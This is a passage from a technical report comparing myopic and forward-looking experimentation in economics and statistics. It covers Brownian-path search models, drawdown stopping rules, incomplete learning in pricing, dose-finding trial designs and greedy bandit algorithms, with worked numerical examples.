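Trying the three-level technology is riskier, because its smallest step leads to a loss of 3 if the technology is harmful. Many real cases lie somewhere in between. Fisher and Hanemann note that if information comes in gradually as development proceeds, the best first step may be medium-sized.

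Their example of learning by doing is oil off the coast of California, where a company can drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site is worth exploiting. They think such cases are not typical in environmental policy, where the doubt is usually about the harm from development or the value of what it would destroy. Biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medical uses through research that costs money but doesn't require cutting the forest down. *Quasi-option value* (1987), the published version of the paper, calls the result that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

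This judgement is less certain for new technologies. Laboratory tests can show whether a chemical is toxic, but a lender with a new kind of loan is unsure mainly about how borrowers will behave once they have it, and outside research can answer only part of that question. Whether to go on or wait therefore depends on which fact is in doubt, and one technology may involve both kinds of doubt.

The possibility of learning by doing can also lead to less development. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) assume that information may arrive on its own, and that developing more makes it more likely to arrive. Deeper drilling, for example, is more likely to show whether there is oil. A decision maker who can only wait for information develops either everything or nothing. If they can also test, they often develop only a part,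 and so may preserve land they would otherwise have developed at once. The same happened with the three-level technology at a belief of 0.6, where the developer did not jump to level 2 because a pilot was informative. Attanasi and Montesano were also surprised to find that testing is worth more when information is more likely to arrive anyway. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) gives firms adopting AI the same choice between full deployment, a pilot and waiting.

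### Where the evidence is clearest

When a decision maker learns by doing and can later move freely in either direction, irreversibility no longer matters, but looking ahead may still mean either going further or holding back. *The Monopolistic Firm, Random Demand, and Bayesian Learning* finds that a learning monopolist's output may be higher than the myopic output, lower, or the same. The most informative output may lie on either side of the myopic one, as in the work on monopoly by Mirman and colleagues, or every output may be equally informative. For instance, if the possible prices are 12 − Q and 8 − Q, they are 4 apart at every output Q, so the firm learns nothing extra by changing output.

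In an example from the duopoly paper by Mirman and colleagues, the price is either 60 − 10Q or 27 − Q², where Q is output. The gap between the two prices does change with output, but a monopolist without costs should produce 3 units in either case, so it would gain nothing from learning which curve is true.

An intermediate level of use may reveal the most about a technology. If a health service gives a new medicine to every patient at once, it has no untreated patients to compare them with. If outcomes vary equally among treated and untreated patients, the comparison is most precise when half of the patients get the medicine. To learn more, a service that would otherwise treat a tenth of its patients should treat more, and one that would otherwise treat nine-tenths should treat fewer.

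### Learning along two dimensions

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in a single model. What a developer knows depends on both its level and the date. At a given level and date, it knows at least as much as it would at any lower level and earlier date. A developer at level 2 in the first year and one at level 1 in the third may each know things the other does not, in which case neither is better informed. A developer at level 2 in the third year knows at least as much as those two would if they pooled their information, and possibly more.

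The developer chooses a level for each date, and this path can never fall. At each date it can raise its level, learning as it goes, and stop at any point. More news may arrive before the next date, when the developer decides again from the level it has reached. Its payoff at each date depends on its current level, and it discounts later payoffs.

Mathematicians who study such two-dimensional processes often assume that the two sources of information are independent. If so, what the developer would learn by waiting at its present level would not improve its current prediction of what it would learn by going higher today. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not assume this, because new information can change what an earlier result means.

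Suppose a drug pilot shows whether a marker in patients' blood goes up or down. One direction means the drug is good and the other means it is bad, but nobody yet knows which is which, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A separate study will settle that question next year. Neither result alone is evidence about whether the drug is good or bad, but together they show which it is.

With the three-level payoffs and a belief of 0.6, the results of the study and the pilot are each worthless without the other. A plan that uses both before deciding on level 2 is worth 4.8δ, which is better than jumping at once if δ exceeds 0.25. A developer that considered them separately would miss this plan. The two results are also not independent, because if the study finds that a rise is the good sign, the chance of seeing a rise in the pilot goes from 50% to 60%.

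The model also includes cases in which a developer who considers the future does better with a lower level than the one that is best for today. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a firm under a regulator's cap on its level. If the firm considered everything it could learn on the way up, but not what it might learn at later dates, it would do best to go right up to the cap. Stopping short keeps a low level available in case bad news arrives later, but the firm gives up some gains in the meantime if the technology turns out to be beneficial.

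In the three-level technology, suppose that the developer is at level 1, that a good pilot result has raised its belief to 0.75, and that the state will become known next period. The developer collects the payoff of its current level every period. Today's expected payoff is 4.5 at level 2 and 0.75 at level 1, so staying at level 1 gives up 3.75. But if the technology is harmful, a developer at level 2 will lose 12 in every later period instead of 3, so staying at level 1 saves an average of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 in each of those periods. With δ = 0.9, these savings outweigh the 3.75 if there are at least two later periods, but not if there is only one.

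Waiting may also make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, for example because researchers find a remedy. In this extension, that change is less likely at higher levels, where harms are harder to fix. In the waiting example, if a harmful technology had a one-in-four chance of becoming beneficial by the next period, waiting would be worth 7δ instead of 6δ.

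The table compares the forward-looking developer's choice today with the myopic one.

| Source of information | Which moves are possible later | Effect of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Each level, with results before the next | Up only | Goes further, or no change |
| Each level, but the developer can skip some | Up only | Further if the myopic choice is to stay, less far if it is to jump |
| Time | Up only | Waits or stops lower, or no change |
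| Time | Down only | Goes further, or no change |
| Time | Up and down | No change |
| The level chosen | Up and down | Towards levels where the evidence is clearer |
| Level and time | Up only | Either way, depending on what each reveals, how soon and at what cost |

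## How do the two kinds of developer explore levels nobody has tried?

In most of the examples so far, the technology was either beneficial or harmful, so the developer could learn from one conclusive result what to expect at every level. Often, though, a result is informative mainly about nearby levels. A drug company that has tested a 50-milligram dose can make a good guess about 55 milligrams but knows much less about 200. Economists model this by giving each level its own unknown payoff and assuming that nearby levels have similar payoffs.

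### Payoffs along a random path

Imagine a graph with the technology's level on the horizontal axis and its payoff on the vertical one. The developer knows the curve only at the levels it has tried. The curve itself is a Brownian motion, which is a continuous random path whose movements over separate stretches are independent of each other. The payoff of level l is

f(l) = κl + σB(l)

where B is a standard Brownian motion. The drift κ is the average change in payoff for each extra unit of level, so a positive drift means that going further tends to help. The volatility σ measures how widely the actual payoffs stray from that trend.

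If the highest level tried so far has a payoff of w, a level at distance d beyond it has an expected payoff of w + κd and a standard deviation of σ√d, where κ is the drift and σ is the volatility. For example, if w is 0, κ is −0.2 and σ is 1, a level one unit further on has an expected payoff of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Four units further on, the expected payoff is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 2.

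The developer knows more about a level that lies between two it has tried. If the payoff is 0 at level 0 and 2 at level 4, the expected payoffs in between lie on the straight line joining those two points, whatever the drift. With a volatility of 1, the standard deviation of the payoff is largest at level 2, at 1, and falls to zero at levels 0 and 4.

Trying a level reveals its payoff exactly, so developers are uncertain only about levels nobody has tried. *Learning in a Correlated World* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) surveys the work that uses this approach, including work on communication and competition between innovating firms.

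### A two-period example

A developer will choose a level in each of two periods. The level it knows yields a payoff of 0 per period, and a new level has an expected payoff of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. A myopic developer stays at the known level because 0 is better than −0.2.

A forward-looking developer that can return to the known level also counts the second period. It will keep the new level if its payoff turns out to be positive and go back otherwise. The chance of a positive payoff is 42%, and the average payoff in those cases is 0.73, so the second period is worth 0.42 × 0.73, or 0.307. Trying the new level therefore changes the developer's total expected payoff by

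−0.2 + 0.307δ

This is positive when δ, the weight on the second period, exceeds about 0.65. A developer with δ above that threshold tries a level that will probably turn out worse than its current one.

A developer gains from trying the new level only if they can go back to the old one. A developer who had to keep the new level would expect −0.2 in both periods and would not try it at any δ.

A developer with a δ of 0.5 rejects this level but might accept a nearer one. If this level is one unit away on a path with a drift of −0.2 and a volatility of 1, a step of 0.16 units has an expected payoff of −0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and is worth about 0.04 over the two periods. Shortening the step reduces the expected loss in proportion to the distance, but reduces the standard deviation only in proportion to the square root of the distance. The option to go back is valuable because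 outcomes vary, so if experimenting has no fixed cost, any developer that places some value on the second period gains from a short enough step.

### Agents who look one or two periods ahead

In the first models of this kind, each agent lives briefly and passes on what it has found. *Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) derives the random path from four axioms about beliefs, and its agents choose between seeking a major discovery and refining an old one. Each major discovery opens a new path, independent of earlier ones. An agent can pay to learn what one new technique is worth, then use either that technique or the best old one. Its payoff is the value of the technique it uses, minus the cost of learning. Because the paths are independent, a disappointing discovery does not make the next one look worse, so agents keep seeking major discoveries after failures.

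Later writers call these agents myopic because they ignore everything after their single choice. But the agents pay for information before making it, so in this report's terms they look one step ahead.

The agents in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander, 2011) are myopic in the stricter sense. Each agent sees which levels earlier agents tried and what happened, then picks a level and receives its payoff, which is higher the closer the outcome is to a target of zero. Suppose an agent's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from the target, the newest level has an outcome of 2, the drift is −1 and the volatility is 1. Going d units further gives an expected loss of (2 − d)² + d, where the last term is the variance. The best step is 1.5, short of the 2 units that would put the expected outcome on target, because each extra unit adds risk. Once an outcome is within 0.5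 of the target, the next agent stays at that level.

Myopic agents may therefore explore a good deal, as long as the new level looks better apart from what they would learn by trying it. Any learning is then a by-product. Callander and Niko Matouschek point out in later work on the same kind of path that a succession of such agents makes the same choices as one long-lived myopic developer.

Garfagnini and Strulovici (2016), in *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies*, give each agent two periods. A young agent chooses a level l to maximise

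E[ f(l) − c(l − F) + δ max{ f(l), M } ]

where F is the highest level anyone has tried, M is the best payoff found so far, and c is the cost of going beyond F. Levels below F cost nothing extra. When old, the agent simply uses the best level it knows. This is the calculation of the two-period example, with a cost of research in place of the negative drift.

Garfagnini and Strulovici (2012), in *Social Learning and Innovation Cycles*, an earlier version of the paper, show that agents take longer steps beyond F when they are more patient or the path is more volatile, and shorter steps when the gap between M and the payoff at F is wider. Suppose the volatility is 1 and each unit beyond F costs 0.2. If the newest level is also the best, an agent that gives both periods equal weight goes 0.99 units beyond F, while one with a δ of 0.5 goes only 0.25 units.

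If the newest level is worse than the best one, a very short step beyond it has almost no chance of beating the best, so it no longer helps. In this example, an agent that weights both periods equally stops going beyond F once the gap between them exceeds about 0.135. A step of 0.99 has a 45% chance of leaving a gap at least that wide.

Once that happens, no later agent goes further either. The payoff at F stays the same and the best known payoff can only rise, so the gap between them never closes. Garfagnini and Strulovici prove that steps beyond the frontier eventually end with probability one, after which agents only try levels between known ones and settle towards a single technology. A generation that considered the benefit to its successors could restart exploration, but agents who live for two periods have no reason to.

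### A developer that looks all the way ahead

Wong (2025), in *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives*, solves the problem for a developer that lives forever. At every moment it receives the payoff of its current level, less a cost c(s) that depends on the speed s at which it moves into untried levels. It maximises the expected value of

∫ r e^(−rt) [ f(l at time t) − c(s at time t) ] dt

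where r is the discount rate, so a lower r means more patience. The factor r in front puts the total in the same units as a payoff per period. Returning to a level it has already tried is immediate and free.

Wong reduces the developer's decision to a single number in three steps, although the problem looks very hard because the developer's knowledge includes the payoff of every level it has passed.

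The developer would only return to the best of the old levels, so it can forget the others. Let M be the payoff of that best level and W the payoff of the newest one. Everything the developer knows about the levels ahead depends on W, because the path continues from there.

Next, suppose every payoff rose by the same amount. Exploring and returning would both become better by that amount, and the choice between them would not change. Only the difference D = M − W matters. This is the drawdown, a term from finance for how far a price has fallen below its peak. (Wong writes it as a negative number.)

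Finally, a developer that goes back to the best level learns nothing new there. If going back was right today, staying there is right tomorrow, so it never resumes exploring. The total value of the developer's position is M + v(D), where v is the option value of exploring further. It satisfies

v(D) = max over s of { −D − c(s) + (s/r) · [ (σ²/2) v″(D) − κ v′(D) ] }

The first term, −D, is what the developer gives up by using the newest level instead of the best one. The second is the cost of moving. The bracket is the expected change in option value from exploring. Its σ² part is positive because v is convex. A rise in the newest payoff helps the developer more than an equal fall hurts, because the developer can always go back to an earlier level.

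Three conditions complete the solution. At the stopping threshold D*, further exploration has no value, so v(D*) = 0. The slope v′(D*) is also zero, because otherwise the developer could do better by stopping a little earlier or later. Finally, v′(0) = −1, because when the newest level is the best so far, the path will almost certainly set another record at once, so the old record has no separate value as a fallback.

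The best plan is to keep exploring until the drawdown reaches D*, then return for good to the best known level. Wong applies this to a firm that does not know its ideal size. The firm grows until its profit has fallen by a certain percentage from its peak, then shrinks back to the size at which profit was highest.

### Patience, volatility and speed

To see how large the effects can be, suppose there is no drift and moving at speed s costs s²/2. A myopic developer would never leave its starting level, because a new level has the same expected payoff and costs something to reach. For a forward-looking developer, solving Wong's equation gives the following figures.

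| Discount rate r | Volatility σ | Option value at a new best | Drawdown at which it stops | Speed at a new best | Speed just before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.40 | 2.65 | 1.67 | 2.30 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.22 | 4.20 | 2.11 | 2.90 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.52 | 6.67 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

With this cost, halving the discount rate raises the stopping threshold by 59%, and doubling the volatility multiplies it by about 2.5. Wong proves more generally that greater patience, higher volatility, higher drift and lower learning costs all make the developer explore faster and tolerate a larger drawdown. Volatility helps because the developer can keep the good surprises and abandon the bad ones.

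The last two columns show that the developer speeds up as its results get worse. A larger drawdown means the developer gives up more in each moment of exploring, which is a reason to finish sooner. It also makes the levels ahead less promising, which is a reason to hurry less. The first effect is always larger. In the example, the best speed satisfies s²/2 = v + D. If the drawdown D grows by 0.1, the option value v falls by less than 0.1, because the developer may end up going back to the best level, where the larger drawdown would not affect it. So v + D rises, and the speed rises too.

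In this model, accelerating in this way is the best response to disappointing results, but only because the developer can move past the levels that produced them. An outsider might mistake it for recklessness, or for a sign that things were going well.

The model also shows why it can be misleading to learn from firms that grew large. Even with no drift, Wong finds that profitability rises in proportion to size among firms that settle at very large sizes. With r = 0.1 and σ = 1, each extra unit of size would go with about 0.47 of extra payoff. This happens because firms that met bad results stopped early, leaving only those whose paths happened to rise to grow large, and not because size itself raises profitability.

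### When only the best result counts

In *Contiguous Search*, Urgun and Yariv (2024) study a developer that receives nothing until it stops exploring. It then collects the best payoff it has found, discounted to the present, minus search costs. This model suits a company that looks for minerals along a vein, or one that tests rising doses of a drug before selling it.

The stopping rule has the same form, and the simplest case is short enough to work out in full. Suppose there is no drift or discounting, the developer moves at a fixed speed, and searching costs c per unit of time. It starts at a payoff of 0 and stops when the drawdown reaches d. Since the path has no drift, the newest payoff is 0 on average when the developer stops. The best payoff is exactly d above the newest one at that moment, so it averages d. The search takes d²/σ² units of time on average, where σ is now the volatility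 per unit of time. The expected net payoff is therefore

d − c d²/σ²

which is highest at d = σ²/(2c). With σ = 1 and c = 0.2, the developer stops at a drawdown of 2.5. It expects to find a payoff of 2.5 and spend half of that on the search. Urgun and Yariv show that with discounting the threshold is still a fixed drawdown, and that a more patient developer accepts a larger one.

Urgun and Yariv's developer chooses different speeds from Wong's. With discounting, it moves fastest when it is about to set a new record or about to stop, and slowest halfway between. A large drawdown doesn't hurt it from day to day, because it does not have to accept the newest payoff. Its speed depends only on how soon it will set a record or stop, and when both are far off, it slows down to save on costs. Without discounting, it keeps a constant speed.

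In both models the developer stops after bad results, because payoffs follow a random path and a poor result means that the levels just beyond are probably poor too. Urgun and Yariv note that some drug trials use a similar rule, in which researchers stop raising the dose when the balance of benefit and toxicity gets much worse than at an earlier dose. In the classic theory of search, by contrast, each option's payoff is independent of the others, and a searcher stops after a good result. A buyer who draws prices at random has no reason to continue after finding a very low price, and learns nothing about the next price from a very high one.

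### Skipping levels

In both solutions, the developer moves along the path without jumping over untried levels. If it jumps, it leaves a gap that it might later want to explore, and it has to keep track of the payoffs at both ends of every gap. Wong argues that a developer with convex costs loses nothing by not jumping, since two short steps cost no more than one long step and reveal more. This argument fails if long jumps are relatively cheap. Bardhi and Callander, quoted in *Space Exploration* (Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov, 2026), call the general problem for a long-lived, forward-looking agent "daunting and largely open".

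Malladi and colleagues solve part of the problem, for paths on which neighbouring prizes can differ only by a limited amount. They prove that a forward-looking searcher should never try a position that cannot beat the best prize found so far, even though the result might be informative, because the searcher can get better information elsewhere. Suppose neighbouring prizes differ by at most 10 cents, the best prize so far is 80 cents, and position 30 holds 20 cents. No position within six places of position 30 can hold more than 80 cents, so the searcher should skip them all. Most people in a laboratory test skipped such positions.

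Forward-looking developers can also take smaller steps than myopic ones. *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2025) considers a searcher who assigns no probabilities to outcomes and tries to limit the worst case, in which they miss a much better option. A myopic searcher stops sooner than this one, typically goes further from what they have already tried, and avoids the extremes.

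Suppose levels run from 0 to 1, the developer has tried only level 0, and the payoff can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of level. The developer wants every level to be close to one it has tried. If it plans a single search, the best choice is 0.67, which leaves no level more than 0.33 from a tried one. If it plans two, the best choices are 0.4 and 0.8, which reduce that distance to 0.2. Compared with 0.67, 0.4 is closer to the level it already knows and 0.8 is closer to the extreme. When nobody has tried the higher levels, a long leap may therefore be a sign that the developer expects to get only one try.

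### The performance trap

So far, the agents on paths without a target have cared only about average payoffs. Callander and Matouschek (2019), in *The Risk of Failure*, study agents who dislike risk and act one after another, each caring only about its own payoff. Agents who perform poorly don't experiment, so they never learn how to improve. Callander and Matouschek call this a performance trap.

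Suppose an agent with payoff w has a utility of w − exp(−w). This agent dislikes risk, but dislikes it less as its payoff rises. Let the drift be 0.1 and the volatility 1, so that going further helps on average. A new level at distance d gives an expected utility of

w + 0.1d − exp(−w + 0.4d)

For very small d, this increases with d only if w is above log 4, about 1.39. An agent with a payoff of 1 stays where it is, one with a payoff of 2 moves 1.5 units further, and one with a payoff of 3 moves 4 units further. Two agents with the same preferences and opportunities may therefore end up further apart because one started with a lower payoff.

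A leader can still get a bad result by chance, and a bad enough one makes it stop exploring and return to its best known level. On average, however, the gap between the two agents grows. Callander and Matouschek also prove that an agent starting above the threshold has some chance of improving in every period forever, because each success leads to a bolder step.

Higher volatility discourages experimentation here, the opposite of its effect in Wong's model. If volatility doubles to 2, the threshold rises from 1.39 to 2.94, and the agent with a payoff of 2 stops experimenting. A myopic agent that dislikes risk considers only the danger in volatility, while a forward-looking agent that can go back also considers the chance of good surprises.

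It is less clear whether the trap would catch agents who look ahead. In their appendix, Callander and Matouschek state that an agent who lives for two periods and starts at or below the threshold would still stay put. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument about short steps. For the agent with a payoff of 1, a step of 0.01 lowers expected utility by about 0.0005 today, while the chance to keep a good result and reverse a bad one adds about 0.054 tomorrow. The agent should take the step even if it gives tomorrow very little weight. Callander and Matouschek also find that later two-period agents always try some untried level, if only one between known levels. The trap therefore seems to require short-sightedness as well as a dislike of risk, or else a fixed cost of trying anything new.

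### When a bad level cannot be abandoned

All the forward-looking agents on these paths can return to earlier levels. Wong considers a developer that can return only gradually, receiving the payoffs of the levels in between as it goes. It still explores until payoffs have fallen far enough, but it may then settle at a level worse than the best it has found, because the best one is too far back.

A developer that can't go back to earlier levels has largely lost its reason to explore. Urgun and Yariv observe that their developer would stop at once if it could not recall earlier finds, since a path without drift offers no expected improvement and searching costs money. With a positive drift, a developer that cares only about average payoffs might still go on, but for the drift rather than the information. Movements along the path are independent, so learning that the newest level is bad doesn't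 help the developer predict whether the next step will lead up or down. A myopic and a forward-looking developer would therefore make the same choices.

With the two-state technology, a bad result was useful even if the developer could not return to an earlier level, because it warned the developer not to go further. On a Brownian path, the developer benefits from a bad result only by retreating to an earlier level. The drawdown rule therefore suits doses, prices and firm sizes, which a company can reverse. If a technology's harm is permanent, a developer following the rule would continue until the harm was as large as the threshold allowed, and could not then undo it.

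The path is also continuous, so a developer that moves along it gradually sees its payoff fall through every value and can stop exactly at the threshold. A real technology might do little harm up to some level and great harm just above it. Even a developer that can go back may then fall far below its threshold before it can stop. Urgun and Yariv mention random processes with sudden jumps as a possible extension, though the jumps they have in mind are breakthroughs.

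## When is ignoring the value of learning costly, and when is it harmless?

A myopic developer updates on whatever evidence it gets, so it will eventually correct its mistakes if evidence keeps arriving. But that evidence depends partly on what the developer does, and the developer may settle on a choice that yields no evidence about the alternatives, a problem economists call incomplete learning.

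### Giving up on the better option

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller that chooses among a few prices without knowing how well the product would sell at each. Suppose the old price earns 50 cents per customer on average. At a new price of one dollar, three-quarters of customers will buy if demand is strong, but only a quarter if it is weak. A myopic seller that puts the probability of strong demand at 0.6 tries the new price, because it expects to earn 55 cents per customer.

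If the first customer refuses, the seller's belief that demand is strong falls to 0.33. The expected revenue per customer at the new price is then only 42 cents, so the seller returns to the old price. Sales at the old price give no information about demand at one dollar, so the seller never revises its belief. The seller gives up on the new price as soon as refusals outnumber sales, and even if demand is strong, there is a one in three chance that this will happen at some point.

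A forward-looking seller persists for longer. If it gives each customer 0.9 times the weight of the one before, it gives up only when refusals outnumber sales by two, and the chance of wrongly abandoning the better price falls to one in nine. With a weight of 0.99, it waits for a margin of four, and the chance falls to one in 81, but it never reaches zero. Rothschild showed that even a seller following an optimal plan may never learn which price is better. Incomplete learning is therefore not proof of a mistake, because at some point another trial costs more than it can be expected to bring in, but the myopic seller is mistaken to stop before that point.

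### A price-setter that gets stuck

A myopic seller can also get stuck without abandoning anything. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which a seller may charge any price p between 0.5 and 1.5. The chance that a customer buys is 1.4 − 0.9p if customers are sensitive to price and 0.8 − 0.3p if they are less sensitive. The best price is 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. The myopic seller maximises its expected revenue from the next customer by charging a price between these two.

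The two demand curves cross at a price of 1, where half of customers buy on both curves, so the seller learns nothing from a sale or a refusal. The myopic price is 1 when the seller believes with probability 2/3 that customers are less sensitive to price. A myopic seller that reaches this belief never changes its belief or its price, although 1 is not the best price on either curve.

Now suppose the seller starts with a belief of 0.5 and charges 0.92. A sale lowers the belief to 0.48 and a refusal raises it to 0.53. If the belief climbs towards 2/3, the price approaches 1, where the curves give nearly the same chance of a sale, so the seller learns less from each customer. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand the belief can never cross 2/3. If customers are less sensitive, the belief is therefore certain to get stuck there. If they are sensitive, it either gets stuck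 or falls correctly to zero. Because beliefs are a martingale, the starting belief of 0.5 must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible final beliefs, 2/3 and 0. The seller therefore has a 75% chance of getting stuck.

The stuck seller earns 0.50 per customer, whereas the right price would earn 0.54 or 0.53. The loss is small but never ends. After 500 simulated customers, the myopic seller had lost as much as 27 customers would have brought in at the right price, and the loss was still growing at a steady rate.

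Forcing the seller to deviate slightly from the myopic price fixes this. One rule forbids prices too close to 1. Under another, the seller charges the myopic price unless the belief comes near 2/3, and then charges a fixed experimental price until the belief has moved away. The best version of the second rule lost only about four customers' worth of profit over 2,000 customers. Forbidding prices within 0.2 of 1 cost about seven customers' worth in total, however long the seller went on, though forbidding only those within 0.05 cost nearly 40. Both rules ensure that the seller's choices keep producing information without calculating its value, and Harrison and colleagues conclude that computing the exact optimum would be pointless in practice.

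Some myopic sellers don't need the repair. In another of their examples, demand follows one of two S-shaped curves, and the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passes 0.54. The jump skips the uninformative price, 0.95, so the seller quickly learns which curve is true and loses less than four customers' worth of profit. The cost of myopia can thus depend on the shape of the demand curve, which a real seller may not know.

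### When skill keeps a firm on an old technology

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a firm that learns how to run a technology by using it. There is a limit to how productive any one technology can become, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. But each switch makes some of the firm's skill useless.

Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, restate the model. Each period the firm picks a setting, such as an oven temperature, and loses more the further it is from the ideal one. With a technology of grade n, its expected profit is

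γⁿ (A − v)

where γ is greater than 1, A is the most it could earn at grade 0 if it knew the technology perfectly, and v is the variance of its belief about the right setting. A skilled firm has a low v, and using the technology lowers v further. Moving up one grade multiplies profit by γ but changes v to αv + s, where α is the part of the old uncertainty that carries over and s is new uncertainty. A firm that considers only this period's profit upgrades if

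γ (A − αv − s) > A − v

Let γ be 1.5, A 0.7, α 0.5 and s 0.25. An expert firm with a v of 0.05 would earn 0.65 by staying and 0.64 by upgrading, so it stays. A novice with a v of 0.30 would earn 0.40 by staying and 0.45 by upgrading, so it upgrades. Both firms learn from what they did, and in the next period the expert earns 0.66 and the novice, upgrading again, earns 0.82. The expert can never earn more than 0.70 with its old technology, while the novice's profit keeps growing by about half each period, even though it never becomes very good at any technology.

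Here a firm falls behind because it is doing well and so has more to lose by switching, whereas in the performance trap a firm that did poorly stayed behind because it would not experiment. Karp and Lee mention industries in post-war Europe and Japan that rebuilt with the latest technology and eventually overtook established industries elsewhere.

They then let firms care about the future. Overtaking is still possible if firms give later profits only a little weight, but not if they are patient enough. The profit from never upgrading has a ceiling, while the profit from upgrading every period grows by a factor of γ. As δ rises towards 1/γ, the total value of upgrading every period grows without limit, so it must eventually exceed the value of staying, even for a firm that starts with little skill. An expert following the same path would earn at least as much at every step, so staying forever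 cannot be its best plan either. In the example, even a firm that knew its old technology perfectly would upgrade if δ were above about 0.11.

Karp and Lee also prove that a forward-looking firm upgrades at every skill level where a myopic one would, and usually at others too. When the forward-looking firm is indifferent between upgrading and waiting, upgrading lowers its current profit. A manager who judged new technologies by their first-year results would therefore reject some upgrades that a patient firm should make.

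### Finding the right dose

Researchers in early cancer trials look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose whose rate of serious toxic reactions is closest to an acceptable target. In many trials, they give each patient, or each small group, the dose that currently looks right. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010), in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, prove that researchers who do this may never find the right dose, however many patients they treat, unless they can make strong assumptions about how toxicity rises with dose.

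Suppose the target is a dose that harms 20% of patients, and the second-lowest dose harms 15%. The second dose is the right choice if the third harms 30%, but the third is right if it harms 20%. Any trial that reliably settles on the second dose in the first case does so after some finite run of results. The same run could occur by chance in the second case, for example if the first few patients on the third dose were unlucky. The trial would then stay at the second dose forever, and further patients would make the estimate for that dose very precise but add no data on the third.

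Azriel and colleagues recommend using the two doses that seem to lie on either side of the target. A trial can even give the apparently better dose with a probability approaching 100%, as long as it never entirely stops using the other.

The ethical case for the myopic rule is that the people in these trials are patients who hope to benefit, and a doctor who gives one of them an apparently worse dose is using that patient to help others. Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, call this concern individual ethics and contrast it with collective ethics, which also counts later patients. Their proposed rule chooses the dose x that minimises

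h(x) + λ E[h′]

where h(x) is the expected loss to the current patient from a dose that is too high or too low. The next patient will get whatever dose looks best after the current result, and h′ is that patient's expected loss. The weight λ says how much the doctor should care about what the current patient's result will teach. A λ of zero gives the myopic rule, and λ can be greater than one because the next patient stands for everyone who comes later.

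*Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (Bartroff and Lai, 2010) compares a myopic design with a forward-looking one in a simulated 24-patient trial of a colon cancer drug. The myopic design penalises overdoses more than underdoses. The forward-looking design chooses each dose by simulating how the rest of the trial would go if later patients got myopic doses. It cut the total loss by about 30%, but raised the share of patients who got more than the maximum tolerated dose from 19.7% to 29.2%.

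The error in the final dose estimate contributes less than 0.02 to the totals of 0.81 and 1.13. Nearly all of the improvement therefore went to patients in the trial, whose doses were closer to the right one on average. This weakens the ethical objection but does not remove it, because patients treated early take a risk that mainly benefits later patients.

The theorem of Azriel and colleagues applies to trials that go on forever, and they note that real ones seldom have more than 50 patients. In their simulations of trials of that size, a common myopic rule sometimes did better than a design that split patients between the two nearest doses. When toxicity rose steeply with dose and the target was 30%, the myopic rule found the right dose in 65% of trials and gave it to 51% of patients, compared with 63% and 37% for the split design. When toxicity rose slowly and the target was 20%, the myopic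 rule found the right dose in only 27% of trials and gave it to 21% of patients, compared with 34% and 24% for the split design.

### When myopic choice is good enough

Computer scientists call a rule greedy if it always picks the option that currently looks best. Much of their research on greedy rules is about when deliberate experiments are unnecessary.

A greedy rule may keep trying different options because the people it serves differ. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider a decision maker who sees a list of facts about each person, such as a medical record, before choosing an option for them. Each option's average reward is a weighted sum of these facts, with unknown weights. Suppose the only fact is a score, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each of two treatments has an average benefit equal to the score times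 an unknown number. If treatment A looks better for patients with +1, treatment B must look better for those with −1. A greedy doctor therefore keeps using both treatments and learns about both.

Their general condition is covariate diversity. For every direction u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ]

must be at least some fixed positive number. The term 1{X·u ≥ 0} keeps only the people on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The condition says that, wherever the boundary lies, the people on that side still differ in every respect that matters for the estimates. With two options, a greedy rule splits people along exactly such a boundary, so each option always gets a varied group. Bastani and colleagues prove that the rule's total shortfall, compared with someone who knew the best option for each person, then grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.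 No rule can achieve a better rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens this kind of result by showing that, if the data are diverse enough, greedy choice nearly matches the best rate any rule could achieve on the same problem.

The condition is hard to meet. It fails if one treatment could look better for everyone, which can happen when each treatment has a fixed benefit that does not depend on the patient. With more than two options, a greedy rule may permanently drop a good one. The condition also does not help a developer that must set one technology level for everybody, because differences between customers then do not lead it to try different levels.

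Even so, greedy choice often does well in practice. Bastani and colleagues report that in a 2018 comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, the greedy rule beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400. A decision maker may not know in advance whether the condition holds, so Bastani and colleagues propose a rule that starts greedy, tests whether each option is getting varied enough data, and experiments only if the test fails.

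Variety is unnecessary if the options are closely related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives an exact condition, called self-identifiability, for when greedy choice works in the long run. The condition holds if knowing any inferior option's true average reward would be enough to show that the option is inferior. Rothschild's pricing problem does not meet it, because knowing that the old price earns 50 cents does not reveal whether the new one earns 75 or 25. A doctor's dosing problem would meet it if a single unknown number determined the relation between dose and toxicity, since the reaction rate at any one dose would then reveal the right dose. But when the condition holds, the problem is so easy that almost any sensible rule succeeds.

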